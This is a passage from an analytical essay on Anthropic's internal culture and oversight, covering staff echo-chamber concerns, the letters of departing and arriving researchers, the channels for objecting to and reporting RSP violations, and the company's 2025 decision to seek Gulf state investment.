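Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, described something like this when he left. Vesti.az's summary of his post, *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, reports that he thought many people at OpenAI had not yet absorbed how large the risk was. He thought people at Anthropic understood it much better but were trapped by that understanding, because it convinced them that the company had to keep going.

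Some employees told Lewis-Kraus openly that AI development should slow down or perhaps stop, and that it would be nice if some external force made everyone take their time. Others thought that holding back would cede ground to more power-hungry competitors. People with either view can support everything Anthropic is doing now, because wanting the whole industry to slow down doesn't mean wanting one's own company to slow down alone. Only the latter puts a chief executive under pressure. Lewis-Kraus said he had not found much conflict inside the company.

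Distrust of OpenAI has united Anthropic since its founding. According to *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, someone who often talked to the co-founders in the early days recalled "grown adults" saying that Sam Altman would bring about the end of the world, and called this "an incredibly productive rallying cry". Amodei still addresses the whole company twice a month, in meetings that employees call "Dario's Vision Quests". One major investor saw him as more of a religious leader than a chief executive. Some employees do recognize his fixation on Altman, and joke that he has "Sama Derangement Syndrome", after Altman's online handle.

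Shared belief also makes the company fast. Olson, in *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, attributes part of its efficiency to a "mission-obsessed culture", and notes that about 2,000 employees launched more than 30 products and features in one month. Meyer quotes Daniel Freeman, who moved from Google to Anthropic, contrasting the company with competitors full of fiefs that are "low-key at war with each other". Feuding departments waste effort, but they also give opponents of a plan somewhere to organise.

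In 2019 the safety team at OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months because it worried that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, might outperform humans at most tasks. This account comes from one former OpenAI leader, who said that the team "felt like a priesthood". The team could act as a check of sorts because many of its colleagues thought differently. At Anthropic, people from that circle run the company and recruit others who share their outlook, so it's less obvious who would now play that role. Amodei has described the advantages of this. Fortune quoted him in February 2026 as saying that he can be entirely unfiltered in a company of people he trusts, "and we try to hire people that we trust".

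If the leaders' theory is correct, though, staff are right to approve of the company's choices. The charge of an echo chamber also requires that staff hold the theory for bad reasons or would keep holding it if the facts changed. A former employee made that charge in November 2026.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to operate computers, and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He quit about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December. In it, he explains that he left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

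He believes that the founders were sincere, that the company selects altruistic employees and leaders, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He argues that these good motives cause the problem, because people who think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify giving up safety principles to stay at the frontier. Over time he became disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

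Zarkesh uses this to explain how the company's strategy changed. At first, he writes, Anthropic was unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Then it came to believe that pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, was desirable and not merely acceptable. He adds two examples of Anthropic giving up safety policies because of competition. It removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI provider does not store a business customer's data.

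He thinks Anthropic has sped up the AI race by advancing the frontier itself, pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement, and helping Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's outputs through distillation. He is more troubled by the company's hostility to its competitors and to China, which he thinks has held back cooperation. He sees these harms as connected, because Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of whoever would otherwise lead. Thinking better of its rivals would make its own acceleration harder to defend on safety grounds, so it has an institutional incentive to go on distrusting them, especially Altman.

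The same incentive affects individuals. People whose identity rests on altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful. Zarkesh had doubts while at Anthropic, but writes that he didn't realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he left and talked to hundreds of people elsewhere in the industry.

He applies this to how the companies might agree to slow down. In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and which AI companies normally keep secret. He calls this "a true olive branch", but grants that OpenAI may prefer this measure because it favors OpenAI, and that it only roughly indicates how much harm a model can do. He worries that every proposed limit will have some reasonable argument against it, and that Anthropic will struggle to separate those arguments from its wish to stay ahead.

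The letter ends by urging Amodei and Altman to talk to each other. Zarkesh objected that a long essay by Amodei gave OpenAI's disclosure a single sentence, and he now thinks his earlier view of Altman was "far too cynical", as EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him. He had once expected Anthropic to be the adult in the room who would bring the others together, according to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026). He recalled that he used to describe the culture as a kind of hive mind, and he urged his former colleagues to get out and talk to other people in the field, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Business Insider, as cited in Faisal's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (2026).

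Zarkesh praises Anthropic's precedents on safety and transparency, its published research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), its work with politicians and its efforts to raise awareness of AI's risks. He also lists recent sacrifices that Anthropic made without waiting for its rivals. It has brought in external evaluators, delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Anthropic can evidently meet the standard he describes, but these sacrifices don't show that staff had any part in the decisions.

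Zarkesh's account of the strategy is better evidence for later periods than for earlier ones, because he arrived more than three years after the founding. He can't have seen Anthropic consider whether to do capabilities research, but he was there for much of the turn towards self-improvement. A company could also pass through the same stages for good reasons. If rivals release stronger models every few months, a company that stays slightly behind may lose the influence it was founded to have. Zarkesh argues that a company reasoning honestly would view rivals more favourably if they started behaving better, and that Anthropic hasn't. One sentence in an essay is thin support for this, and the conversations that changed his mind included many with employees of other AI companies, who probably view their own employers favourably.

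His account of himself is more persuasive because it includes an awkward admission. He writes that he questioned the company's effect on the world while sharing the biases that made it look good, which is what one would expect in an echo chamber.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made the opposite move a year earlier. He had spent almost seven years investigating the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He explained why he was moving in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), days before he started work on Claude's "constitution", which describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have.

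Carlsmith has described Anthropic's dangers as bluntly as almost any of its critics. He sees a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's entire future, and he thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster. He believes no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that in a wiser world no company would be allowed to try.

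He joined anyway. The field looks worse to him without Anthropic, because he expects the company to do useful things that only a leading developer can do, such as sharing credible evidence of danger. He is less sure than he would like to be that this outweighs the company's contribution to the race. But he does not think his choice depends on the answer, since a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, and he thought himself unusually well suited to this job.

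Carlsmith therefore accepted part of the leaders' theory before his first day. He holds that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway, and that this does not oblige Anthropic to shut down alone. A critic could fairly say that even the gloomiest recruit arrives already persuaded on the most important point. But Carlsmith also thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, a possibility that the theory, as Zarkesh describes it, leaves no room for. He wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would do so. An internal check needs employees who believe that such a time may come and who would recognise it when it did. One of the essay's first commenters asked him what the conditions would be.

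Carlsmith also saw the risk of an echo chamber. He noted that people absorb the views of those around them, and that having so many safety researchers at one company might encourage groupthink and make others reluctant to criticise it. He planned to stay in touch with people who think differently, and to manage his finances so that he could easily leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. Anthropic agreed that he could write freely on anything except his work there, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He refused to promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', since his colleagues might be right.

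He also thought he was substantially more worried about AI escaping human control than the median person at Anthropic, among both leaders and staff. If he was right, the interview does not select for the most worried applicants. Because he published this before he started, outsiders will be able to compare it with what he writes later. He showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, so it may be a little more tactful than his private opinion.

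### Whether growth has weakened the filter

Both arguments assume that the filter works. Nolan's sources worry that growth has strained the culture. Amodei seems to share that worry, since a source told Axios that he had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. The company was advertising more than 500 jobs in August 2026, about 90 of them in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering, according to Fore. A salesperson may care about the mission as much as a researcher does, but will rarely be in a position to notice that a training run is dangerous.

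Some of this may be nostalgia. Early recruits who knew Anthropic as a company of effective altruists were surprised to find deeply ambitious high achievers there alongside what one recruit called "armchair philosophers". But fast growth weakens a hiring filter in two ways that don't depend on anyone's memory. The first is that when a company doubles its staff within a year and lets people interview after 30 days, new hires help choose many of its recruits.

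The mix of applicants also changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the interview passes 90% of the candidates who would truly accept losing their stock and 50% of those who only say they would. If 60% of applicants are sincere, 73% of those who pass are sincere, which is (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). If fame and high pay attract enough insincere applicants to lower the sincere share to 20%, the figure falls to 31%, although the interview is as good as before. To get back to 73% while still passing 90% of the sincere candidates, interviewers could pass only about one in twelve of the insincere ones, some of whom have paid for coaching.

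Anthropic's strained relations with the wider safety movement could further shrink the pool of applicants who sincerely care about safety. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters at the time of the listing, and that some prominent AI safety figures who used to be its allies now call it a threat. Researchers who listen to them may stop applying. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision, and the company warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

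Hiring more people who don't care about the mission would weaken the echo chamber as well as the check, since they have no particular attachment to the leaders' theory either. But this is unlikely to make decisions safer, because when people who joined for the money or the research disagree with the leaders, they will mostly want to move faster and spend less, as the finance team did over the classifiers.

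### What would tell the two apart

Much of the available evidence fits both arguments. Under either one, we would expect worried employees, few departures, little open conflict and a willingness to spend money on safeguards. Even costly safeguards don't help much in deciding between the two if they let the company stay at the frontier, because the leaders' theory recommends such safeguards.

The echo chamber argument can be tested by looking at plans that would keep Anthropic ahead but reduce safety. The argument would be seriously weakened if many employees opposed such a plan before leaders had committed to it, and objected to the plan itself, not just to how it would be carried out. Zarkesh's account implies that such objections were rare or had little influence.

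It would also help to know which candidates the interview screens out. The stock question measures willingness to make a sacrifice, and a candidate could answer it perfectly while believing that Anthropic should stop building frontier models immediately. Whether the interview selects for conscience or for agreement with the strategy depends on whether interviewers regularly recommend such candidates or reject them as a poor fit. Carlsmith's hiring can't settle this, because he doesn't think Anthropic should stop unilaterally.

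A survey could separate selection from persuasion. Anthropic could ask employees anonymously, when they join and again two years later, what would have to happen for the company to stop on its own and how far they trust OpenAI to keep an agreement. If new recruits already give the leaders' answers, the hiring process explains the agreement. If their answers vary at first and later converge, the culture is probably the cause, unless outside events moved everyone in the same direction. People who left for reasons unrelated to disagreements, such as a move to another city, would make a good comparison group.

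Zarkesh predicts that Anthropic's staff will keep finding reasons to distrust any limit that threatens the company's lead. The AI companies' negotiations over slowing down can test this. Zarkesh will have been wrong if a rival accepts a verifiable limit that puts it at a disadvantage and a large group of Anthropic employees then presses Amodei to match it.

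## Arguing with the chief executive and reporting violations

An Anthropic employee can argue with the leadership about anything, often with Dario Amodei himself, but nobody has to act on what she says. If she thinks the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), she can also file a formal report, which the company must investigate. Reports can only concern rules the company already has.

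### Memos and Vision Quests

Amodei has his own Slack channel, where he posts his thoughts and answers employees' questions during the week. He also gives fortnightly talks, called "Vision Quests". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he speaks for an hour from a document of three or four pages, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics, and a large part of the company attends. According to the website Founded, he writes the document himself, uses no slides and discusses the company's missteps. Palazzolo wrote in *The Cult of Anthropic* that the talks have "more than slight religious overtones" and that some researchers call the staff "cultish".

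Amodei told an interviewer that he wants a reputation for telling the company the truth and admitting problems, without the defensive language a company needs in public. If he manages this, his staff are better informed than many of Google's reportedly were about its classified Pentagon deal. But published descriptions of his talks to staff mostly show him explaining the company's strategy, and it is mostly unclear from them whether he does so while staff could still change it or after he has settled it.

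Amodei's candour also depends on staff keeping his messages private, and each leak gives him a reason to tell them less. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, he told employees on Slack that part of the trouble was his refusal to donate to Trump or offer him "dictator-style" praise. The Information published the message soon afterwards, as its profile *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* recounts.

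He has written such memos since the company's early days. In one from 2022, which became public through court records, he estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes this from a Washington Post report based on interviews with more than a dozen people who know the company's culture. The Post concluded that his writing and talks had created a set of beliefs that people inside treat as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development.

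Those beliefs make some objections much easier to raise than others. An employee who says a safeguard is too weak appeals to a fear her colleagues share, but one who says Anthropic should stop training larger models has to dispute that the technology is inevitable, and probably that China is a danger, before they will take the proposal seriously. A former employee who left in 2026 told the Post that people at Anthropic thought acquiring more power was responsible because they would use it responsibly. Someone who reasons that way can accept almost any criticism of how the company uses its power without doubting that it should have more.

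### What happens to an objection

If a researcher thinks a planned product is dangerous and posts her reasons in Amodei's channel, she immediately reaches more colleagues than she would by emailing her manager. If Amodei replies, those colleagues can read his answer too, and a weak one will lose him some of the trust he needs from them. Founded reports that his long posts draw equally long replies, and that these exchanges form a running archive of the company's internal debates. Anyone with access to that archive could check whether staff objected to a decision before the leaders made it, which outsiders usually have to guess.

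But the researcher also risks losing an argument to the chief executive in front of everyone she works with. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's approach to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. Dalio encouraged employees to criticise even senior people, and some critics thought such bluntness could make employees more guarded.

She may not get an answer from Amodei. He weighs in on big strategic questions, such as whether Anthropic should design its own chips, but leaves pay, reorganisations and most of the organisation chart to others, chiefly his sister Daniela. Senior executives compare him to a lighthouse, because whatever his attention lands on gets a lot of focus. As Anthropic grows, he has less attention for each employee. If one employee in a hundred raised a serious objection each week, he would have had about one a week to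 answer at the start of 2023 and about 50 in late 2026. He could not give 50 thoughtful replies a week for long, so most objections must now go to managers or go unanswered.

The published accounts of these arguments do not name a decision that Amodei changed because an employee argued against it. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, since the arguments are confidential. The Information's profile provides slightly better evidence. Its reporters interviewed people close to Anthropic, few of whom could name anyone with a notable influence on Amodei besides his sister, the five other co-founders and his wife. Some investors complained that he ignores even experienced technology executives. When a director suggested a campaign to improve AI's public image, Amodei refused, saying that "the stakes here are more existential".

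This could mean that ordinary staff have no chance of persuading him, since he turns down people with far more formal power. But his researchers would probably have disliked a publicity campaign that played down the dangers of AI, so his refusal would also make sense if he cares more about his staff's opinion than his investors'.

Amodei's arguments with outsiders give some idea of how he responds to criticism. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, published nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, and Amodei wrote a long public reply. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. By his summary, Amodei regarded four of the items as ordinary business, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. He said flexibility required two more, the rewriting of the RSP and a separate compliance framework that Calvin considered weaker. He agreed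 that Anthropic could have handled the other three better, namely a letter to Congress about Claude breaking into real computer systems, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill that would have overridden much state law on AI.

So he admitted mistakes in how Anthropic dealt with Congress and the public, but none in what it was building or in its safety rules. He said that much of what Calvin disliked followed from the company's long-standing strategy, and that this strategy works much better if Anthropic is at the frontier. If he argues the same way on Slack, employees will often persuade him that the company is carrying out a plan badly, but when they criticise the plan itself, he will courteously explain why it is right.

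Anthropic handled criticism of the rewritten RSP similarly. It issued version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. By 2 April it had amended two passages because readers found them unclear, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). One amendment stated more explicitly that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks it should. Anthropic wrote that neither change significantly altered the substance, and did not say whether any of the readers were employees.

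### Losing the arguments

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Ivan Vendrov's memoir of October 2022 to May 2023, is the most detailed inside account of such arguments. Vendrov took the job after a co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder. He expected to help decide how Anthropic would use its models for good. By November he had learned that the leaders had already made most of those decisions, and that the company was pursuing projects such as automated customer support to raise money for larger models. He also doubted that Anthropic's main approach to alignment would work for much more capable systems.

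He found the leadership "very responsive to criticism", his colleagues brilliant and the company's approach open to evidence. He knew he tended to like his own theories too much, so he decided to be more open-minded. In December a friend told him he was obviously not happy at Anthropic, and he agreed. He had a gut feeling that Anthropic wasn't doing what mattered but, in his words, he "can't win any of the arguments", so he concluded he had to work harder and find stronger evidence.

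The leaders may have been right. Vendrov had been there for two months, and they had thought about the strategy for years. But the company's plan would go ahead unless he won the argument, even if the leaders didn't persuade him. Settling questions by debate tends to favour whoever already has a plan and has defended it many times. It also does little for someone who can't yet say what is wrong. Vendrov was troubled that AI companies were giving their assistants the character of a "traumatized bureaucrat", and wrote in his journal that he didn't know why this was bad, "but it is". He talked about it late into the night with two people outside the company. A worry like that might be correct, but it would be hard to defend in a Slack thread.

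Disagreement didn't always lead to an argument. When someone said at lunch that everyone was there because they worried about AI destroying humanity, a teammate of Vendrov's replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. There was an awkward pause, and the conversation moved on. When Vendrov complained to his manager that he wasn't getting to work on the projects he believed in, the manager told him to work longer hours so he could do both. The manager had the power to act on the complaint, but the company's priorities stayed the same.

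Vendrov warns readers not to take his account as a description of what Anthropic is like. He was junior and wrote down very little at the time, so he relies on memory, which favours the emotional moments. He also reconstructs the dialogue and changes identifying details. But he praises how the leaders took criticism, which someone who resented them probably wouldn't have done. Arguing was easier then, because the company was small enough for a new recruit to have a long talk with a co-founder. If he couldn't change its strategy then, a junior employee among 5,000 probably can't now, except by persuading someone more senior.

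### Who supplies the reasons

In a 2025 dispute over Anthropic's governance, some critics argued that open debate inside the company gives employees false confidence. Outsiders saw a series of decisions that seemed to go against the company's mission, such as seeking investment from Gulf states. Employees heard a usually plausible explanation for each and went on trusting the leadership. But the explanations came from the people who had made the decisions and who knew things the employees didn't. Staff would feel reassured whether the leaders were faithfully pursuing the mission or had drifted from it and were good at persuading people.

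Employees told one critic that Amodei does not avoid probing questions and that his answers are compelling. The critic replied that anyone skilled at reassuring clever people would give the same impression.

Amodei is a strong arguer, and the better he argues, the less an employee should learn from being convinced by him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks a disputed decision has a 70% chance of serving the mission, and that his explanation would convince her 95% of the time if the decision is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. If it convinces her, her estimate should rise only to 73%, which is (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8). If it doesn't, her estimate should fall to 37%. She should therefore give the most weight to the rare occasions when he fails to convince her.

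One employee replied that it was extremely implausible that the leaders were coordinating to deceive staff. Anthropic is full of people who quit OpenAI over that kind of behaviour, and a conspiracy would be hard to keep up among them. The employee thought it much more likely that well-meaning leaders held biased beliefs about what would help the mission, or reported things selectively without feeling that they were deceiving anyone. Projects could also go wrong because nobody senior was paying attention. Employees can address such problems by learning whose work needs checking.

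This is a good answer to the charge of a plot, but the critics can accept it and still make most of their case. Employees who hear a selective account will reach the wrong conclusion even if the person giving it is sincere. The critics suggested that employees write down in advance what evidence would make them leave, so that a good explanation can't change their standard later. Talking to people outside the company also helps, as Zarkesh found after he quit.

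Under the current version of the RSP, outside reviewers may receive nearly complete copies of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and publish their criticisms. Anthropic wants its employees, as well as the public, to take these reviews seriously. But it has committed to a review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report covers models capable of automating AI research and the public version omits important information.

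### Reporting a violation

In 2024, *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announced a new formal channel through which employees could anonymously report concerns about the company's compliance with the RSP to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An employee explained at the time that a person could file a report from a private device, even after leaving the company, and would receive a random password to log in again and exchange messages with the investigator. Reports went by default to the officer, who was then the co-founder Sam McCandlish, but anyone who distrusted him could go to the board of directors, where the contact was Daniela Amodei. The employee admitted that beyond promising not to retaliate, the company could do little to protect someone who reported a fact that only one person could have known.

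A commenter on the post wanted Anthropic to publish the policy, or at least to let an outside auditor read it and give a public verdict. Anthropic eventually published it. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, analysed the policy and found that Anthropic takes anonymous reports through an outside service called NAVEX, which research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seem able to use. But the policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Complaints about other misconduct or lawbreaking fall under other policies, which were not public when AIWI wrote. In February 2026 Anthropic added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

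Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, lets staff choose who receives a report. The options must include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. The company has to investigate promptly, correct any problem, and document its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. If a confirmed violation involves a serious safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

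Anthropic promises to protect anyone who reports a violation from retaliation, and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. The former employees who talked to the Washington Post in November still insisted on anonymity to avoid retaliation. This suggests that some people who know Anthropic well don't expect it to take criticism calmly. It doesn't show that the protection fails, because they were talking about the company's culture and beliefs, which the reporting policy doesn't cover.

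The arrangements are weakest for complaints about the company's leaders. The RSP requires at least one recipient of a report about the officer's conduct to be a board member, but it has no similar requirement for reports about the chief executive. The board member also need not be independent of the leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on the board, and under the 2024 arrangement the company gave the role to one of them.

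As of the end of April 2026, Anthropic's public change log doesn't give the number of staff reports or their outcomes, so outsiders can't tell whether employees use the reporting channel often or have never used it. Publishing how many reports the company received and confirmed each year would reveal very little about the people who made them.

### Complaints about the rules themselves

Where a complaint ends up depends on its subject. The table applies the July 2026 version of the RSP to five complaints an employee might have.

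| Complaint | Where it can go | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Risk Report is more than six months late | A non-compliance report | Whoever investigates, with a quarterly update to the board |
| A draft Risk Report understates a danger | Internal feedback on the draft | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| The public version leaves out something important | A concern raised by staff who have read the full version | The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can require an outside review, if the models are capable enough |
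| The company is training a model too soon | Slack, a manager, or feedback on a Risk Report | The chief executive and the officer |
| The RSP's rules are too weak | Slack or a manager | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer |

Feedback on a draft Risk Report is probably the most useful formal route for someone who thinks a model is dangerous. Anthropic has to ask for internal criticism of each report, and sends it to the chief executive and the officer along with the draft. The directors and the trustees receive the criticism after those two decide, which is normally too late to change the decision. But when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Critics think Anthropic relies on this argument too much, so a well-informed objection would probably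 matter most here. At least 200 employees receive the full report. They would be only about 4% of a staff of 5,000, but they presumably include many of the people best able to spot an error.

Anthropic can change the RSP without consulting its staff. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version before the day it takes effect. When the company dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, an employee who thought the pledge essential could not have reported the change as a violation, because properly changing the policy doesn't violate it.

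The rewriting also left employees with less to report. Anthropic now publishes goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments". An employee can point out a missed goal, but she has no violation to report unless Anthropic fails to admit the miss. Under the old rules, she could have reported the company for training a model without the safeguards it had promised.

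In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its own review had found four cases in which it had not followed the RSP to the letter. In one, it had finished its evaluations three days after the required three-month interval. It judged that none of the four had created more than minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months in the new version of the policy. It gave the sensible reason that a tight deadline led to rushed and worse evaluations. But if an employee had reported the delay, the company would have settled her complaint by relaxing the rule.

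## The decision to seek Gulf investment

On 20 July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff on Slack that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Sixteen months earlier, it had turned away buyers from Saudi Arabia. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no rule about who may invest in Anthropic, so employees who objected could argue against the decision but had no violation to report. Amodei's message leaked almost immediately, so outsiders can read how he defended the awkward change to the people most likely to dislike it.

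### Saudi and Emirati money in 2024

The issue first came up because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had bought Anthropic shares for $500 million in 2021, went bankrupt. By March 2024 its stake of about 8% was worth more than $1 billion, and bankers were selling it. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers, and one of CNBC's sources said that executives had cited national security. Trade publications such as The Block repeated the story, but it rests on CNBC's anonymous sources.

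Those sources also said that the Amodeis, who could object to a buyer, did not plan to object to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund owned by Abu Dhabi. Later that month ATIC Third International Investment, a company linked to Mubadala, agreed to pay about $500 million for some of the shares, making it the largest buyer in a first sale worth $884 million. The proceeds went to FTX's bankruptcy estate, not to Anthropic. But an arm of the Abu Dhabi government owned part of Anthropic more than a year before Dario Amodei told his staff he wanted money from the Emirates.

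This makes the 2025 change smaller than some accounts suggest. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) states that the company first ruled out the region's money on national security and moral grounds, "only to backtrack". CNBC's report supports only a refusal of Saudi money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source of capital Anthropic had previously ignored. This is probably closest to the truth, since Anthropic had refused one country and hadn't asked the others. Still, Amodei wrote to his staff as though he were giving something up, so he presumably thought they believed the refusal was broader.

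### The memo

The magazine *Wired* obtained the message and published long passages from it the next day. Amodei had set out arguments for and against, and his main argument in favour was that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without access to it. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes the passage, which begins "If we want to stay on the frontier". The argument depends mostly on that condition. The sum would not have persuaded an employee who rejected the leaders' theory that a careful company must have one of the best models, and one who accepted the theory could dispute only how much the money would help.

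Amodei admitted that the investment would enrich "dictators", called this a real downside and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He was right, and that principle is easy to reject because any successful company makes some bad people richer. It is harder to answer the objection that authoritarian governments would gain a stake in a technology he expected to decide the balance of power. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the memo with his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarians cannot overpower them.

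He answered by distinguishing investment from control of what he called the supply chain of AI, such as advanced chips and the huge data centres that train models. He argued that a government controlling these could gain military dominance or leverage over democracies, whereas an investor only gets a return. Anthropic would therefore seek a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" and continue to oppose large training clusters in the Gulf.

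Amodei didn't think this separation was secure. Investors who might put money into later rounds would have some "soft power", he wrote, which would make it harder to turn down their other requests. He worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some of those requests. He planned to see how much it could raise without agreeing, which he guessed was still many billions, and to hold firm if the funds asked for more.

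In a section headed "Erosion of standards", he wrote that Anthropic had urged the US government to keep big data centres out of the Middle East because, without a ban, each company would gain by getting closer to Gulf governments than its rivals had. The campaign failed. Most rivals now seemed happy to do their largest training runs in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, he wrote, and Anthropic had to make up some of its disadvantage while remaining less objectionable than they were.

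Amodei expected people to call this hypocrisy and answered in advance that a company can consistently want a ban for everyone and, if the ban fails, reluctantly do what the others do. That is coherent, just as a country can campaign for a disarmament treaty and keep its weapons until others sign. But the argument has no clear limit. If rivals gained enough from training models in Abu Dhabi, the same reasoning would support Anthropic training there too. Only the distinction between taking Gulf money and putting data centres in the Gulf prevents this, and the memo, as published, relied on Amodei's own resolve to keep to it. The memo set no cap on how much of a funding round could come from the Gulf.

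Critics thought that Anthropic had given up a principle for money. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* called the decision a major reversal and accused Amodei of ignoring his conscience once he saw the sums involved. Kurko's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (2025) also described an "ethical reversal", though one that might have been unavoidable. A spokesperson told *Wired* that Anthropic still believed the supply chain for frontier AI should be on American soil, and that the Middle East, like other regions, could benefit from AI's commercial uses.

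Amodei never disputed that money was the reason for seeking Gulf investment. He and his critics disagree about which principle the company had held. The company abandoned its principle if that principle was that Gulf autocracies should not profit from Anthropic. If the principle was that they should not control the means of making powerful AI, the company had kept it so far, and the critics are predicting that it will abandon that principle too.

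### The money that followed

Six weeks later, on 2 September 2025, Anthropic listed the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), the country's sovereign wealth fund, among the significant investors in its $13 billion Series F funding round. QIA (2025) also announced the investment that day. A round that large usually takes a while to arrange, so Anthropic was probably already talking to investors when Amodei wrote to his staff.

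Abu Dhabi followed in February 2026 through MGX, a state-backed investment company. Shortly before Series G closed, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing a contribution of hundreds of millions of dollars. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, confirms that MGX took part in that round and in Series H in May. Anthropic named MGX, but not QIA, among the significant investors in Series H. Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news service, reports that QIA took part in both 2026 rounds, so its share of Series H was probably smaller than those of the funds Anthropic named.

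| Date | Transaction | Total | Gulf investors and known sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | First sale of FTX's shares | $884 million, none of it to Anthropic | ATIC Third International Investment (Abu Dhabi), about $500 million |
| September 2025 | Series F, valuing Anthropic at $183 billion | $13 billion | QIA, undisclosed |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | MGX, reportedly hundreds of millions; QIA, undisclosed |
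| May 2026 | Series H, valuing Anthropic at $965 billion | $65 billion | MGX and QIA, undisclosed |

The three private rounds raised $108 billion, including $15 billion in Series H that large cloud companies had already committed. If MGX invested between $100 million and $1 billion in Series G, it supplied 0.3% to 3.3% of that round. The other Gulf sums could be much larger, but no published figure is close to the $100 billion that Amodei had in mind.

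In hindsight, Anthropic seems to have needed this money less than he feared. By October 2026, Mowshowitz noted, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its November listing raised at least $81 billion more, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). Other governments' funds also had plenty to invest, including Singapore's GIC, which co-led Series H.

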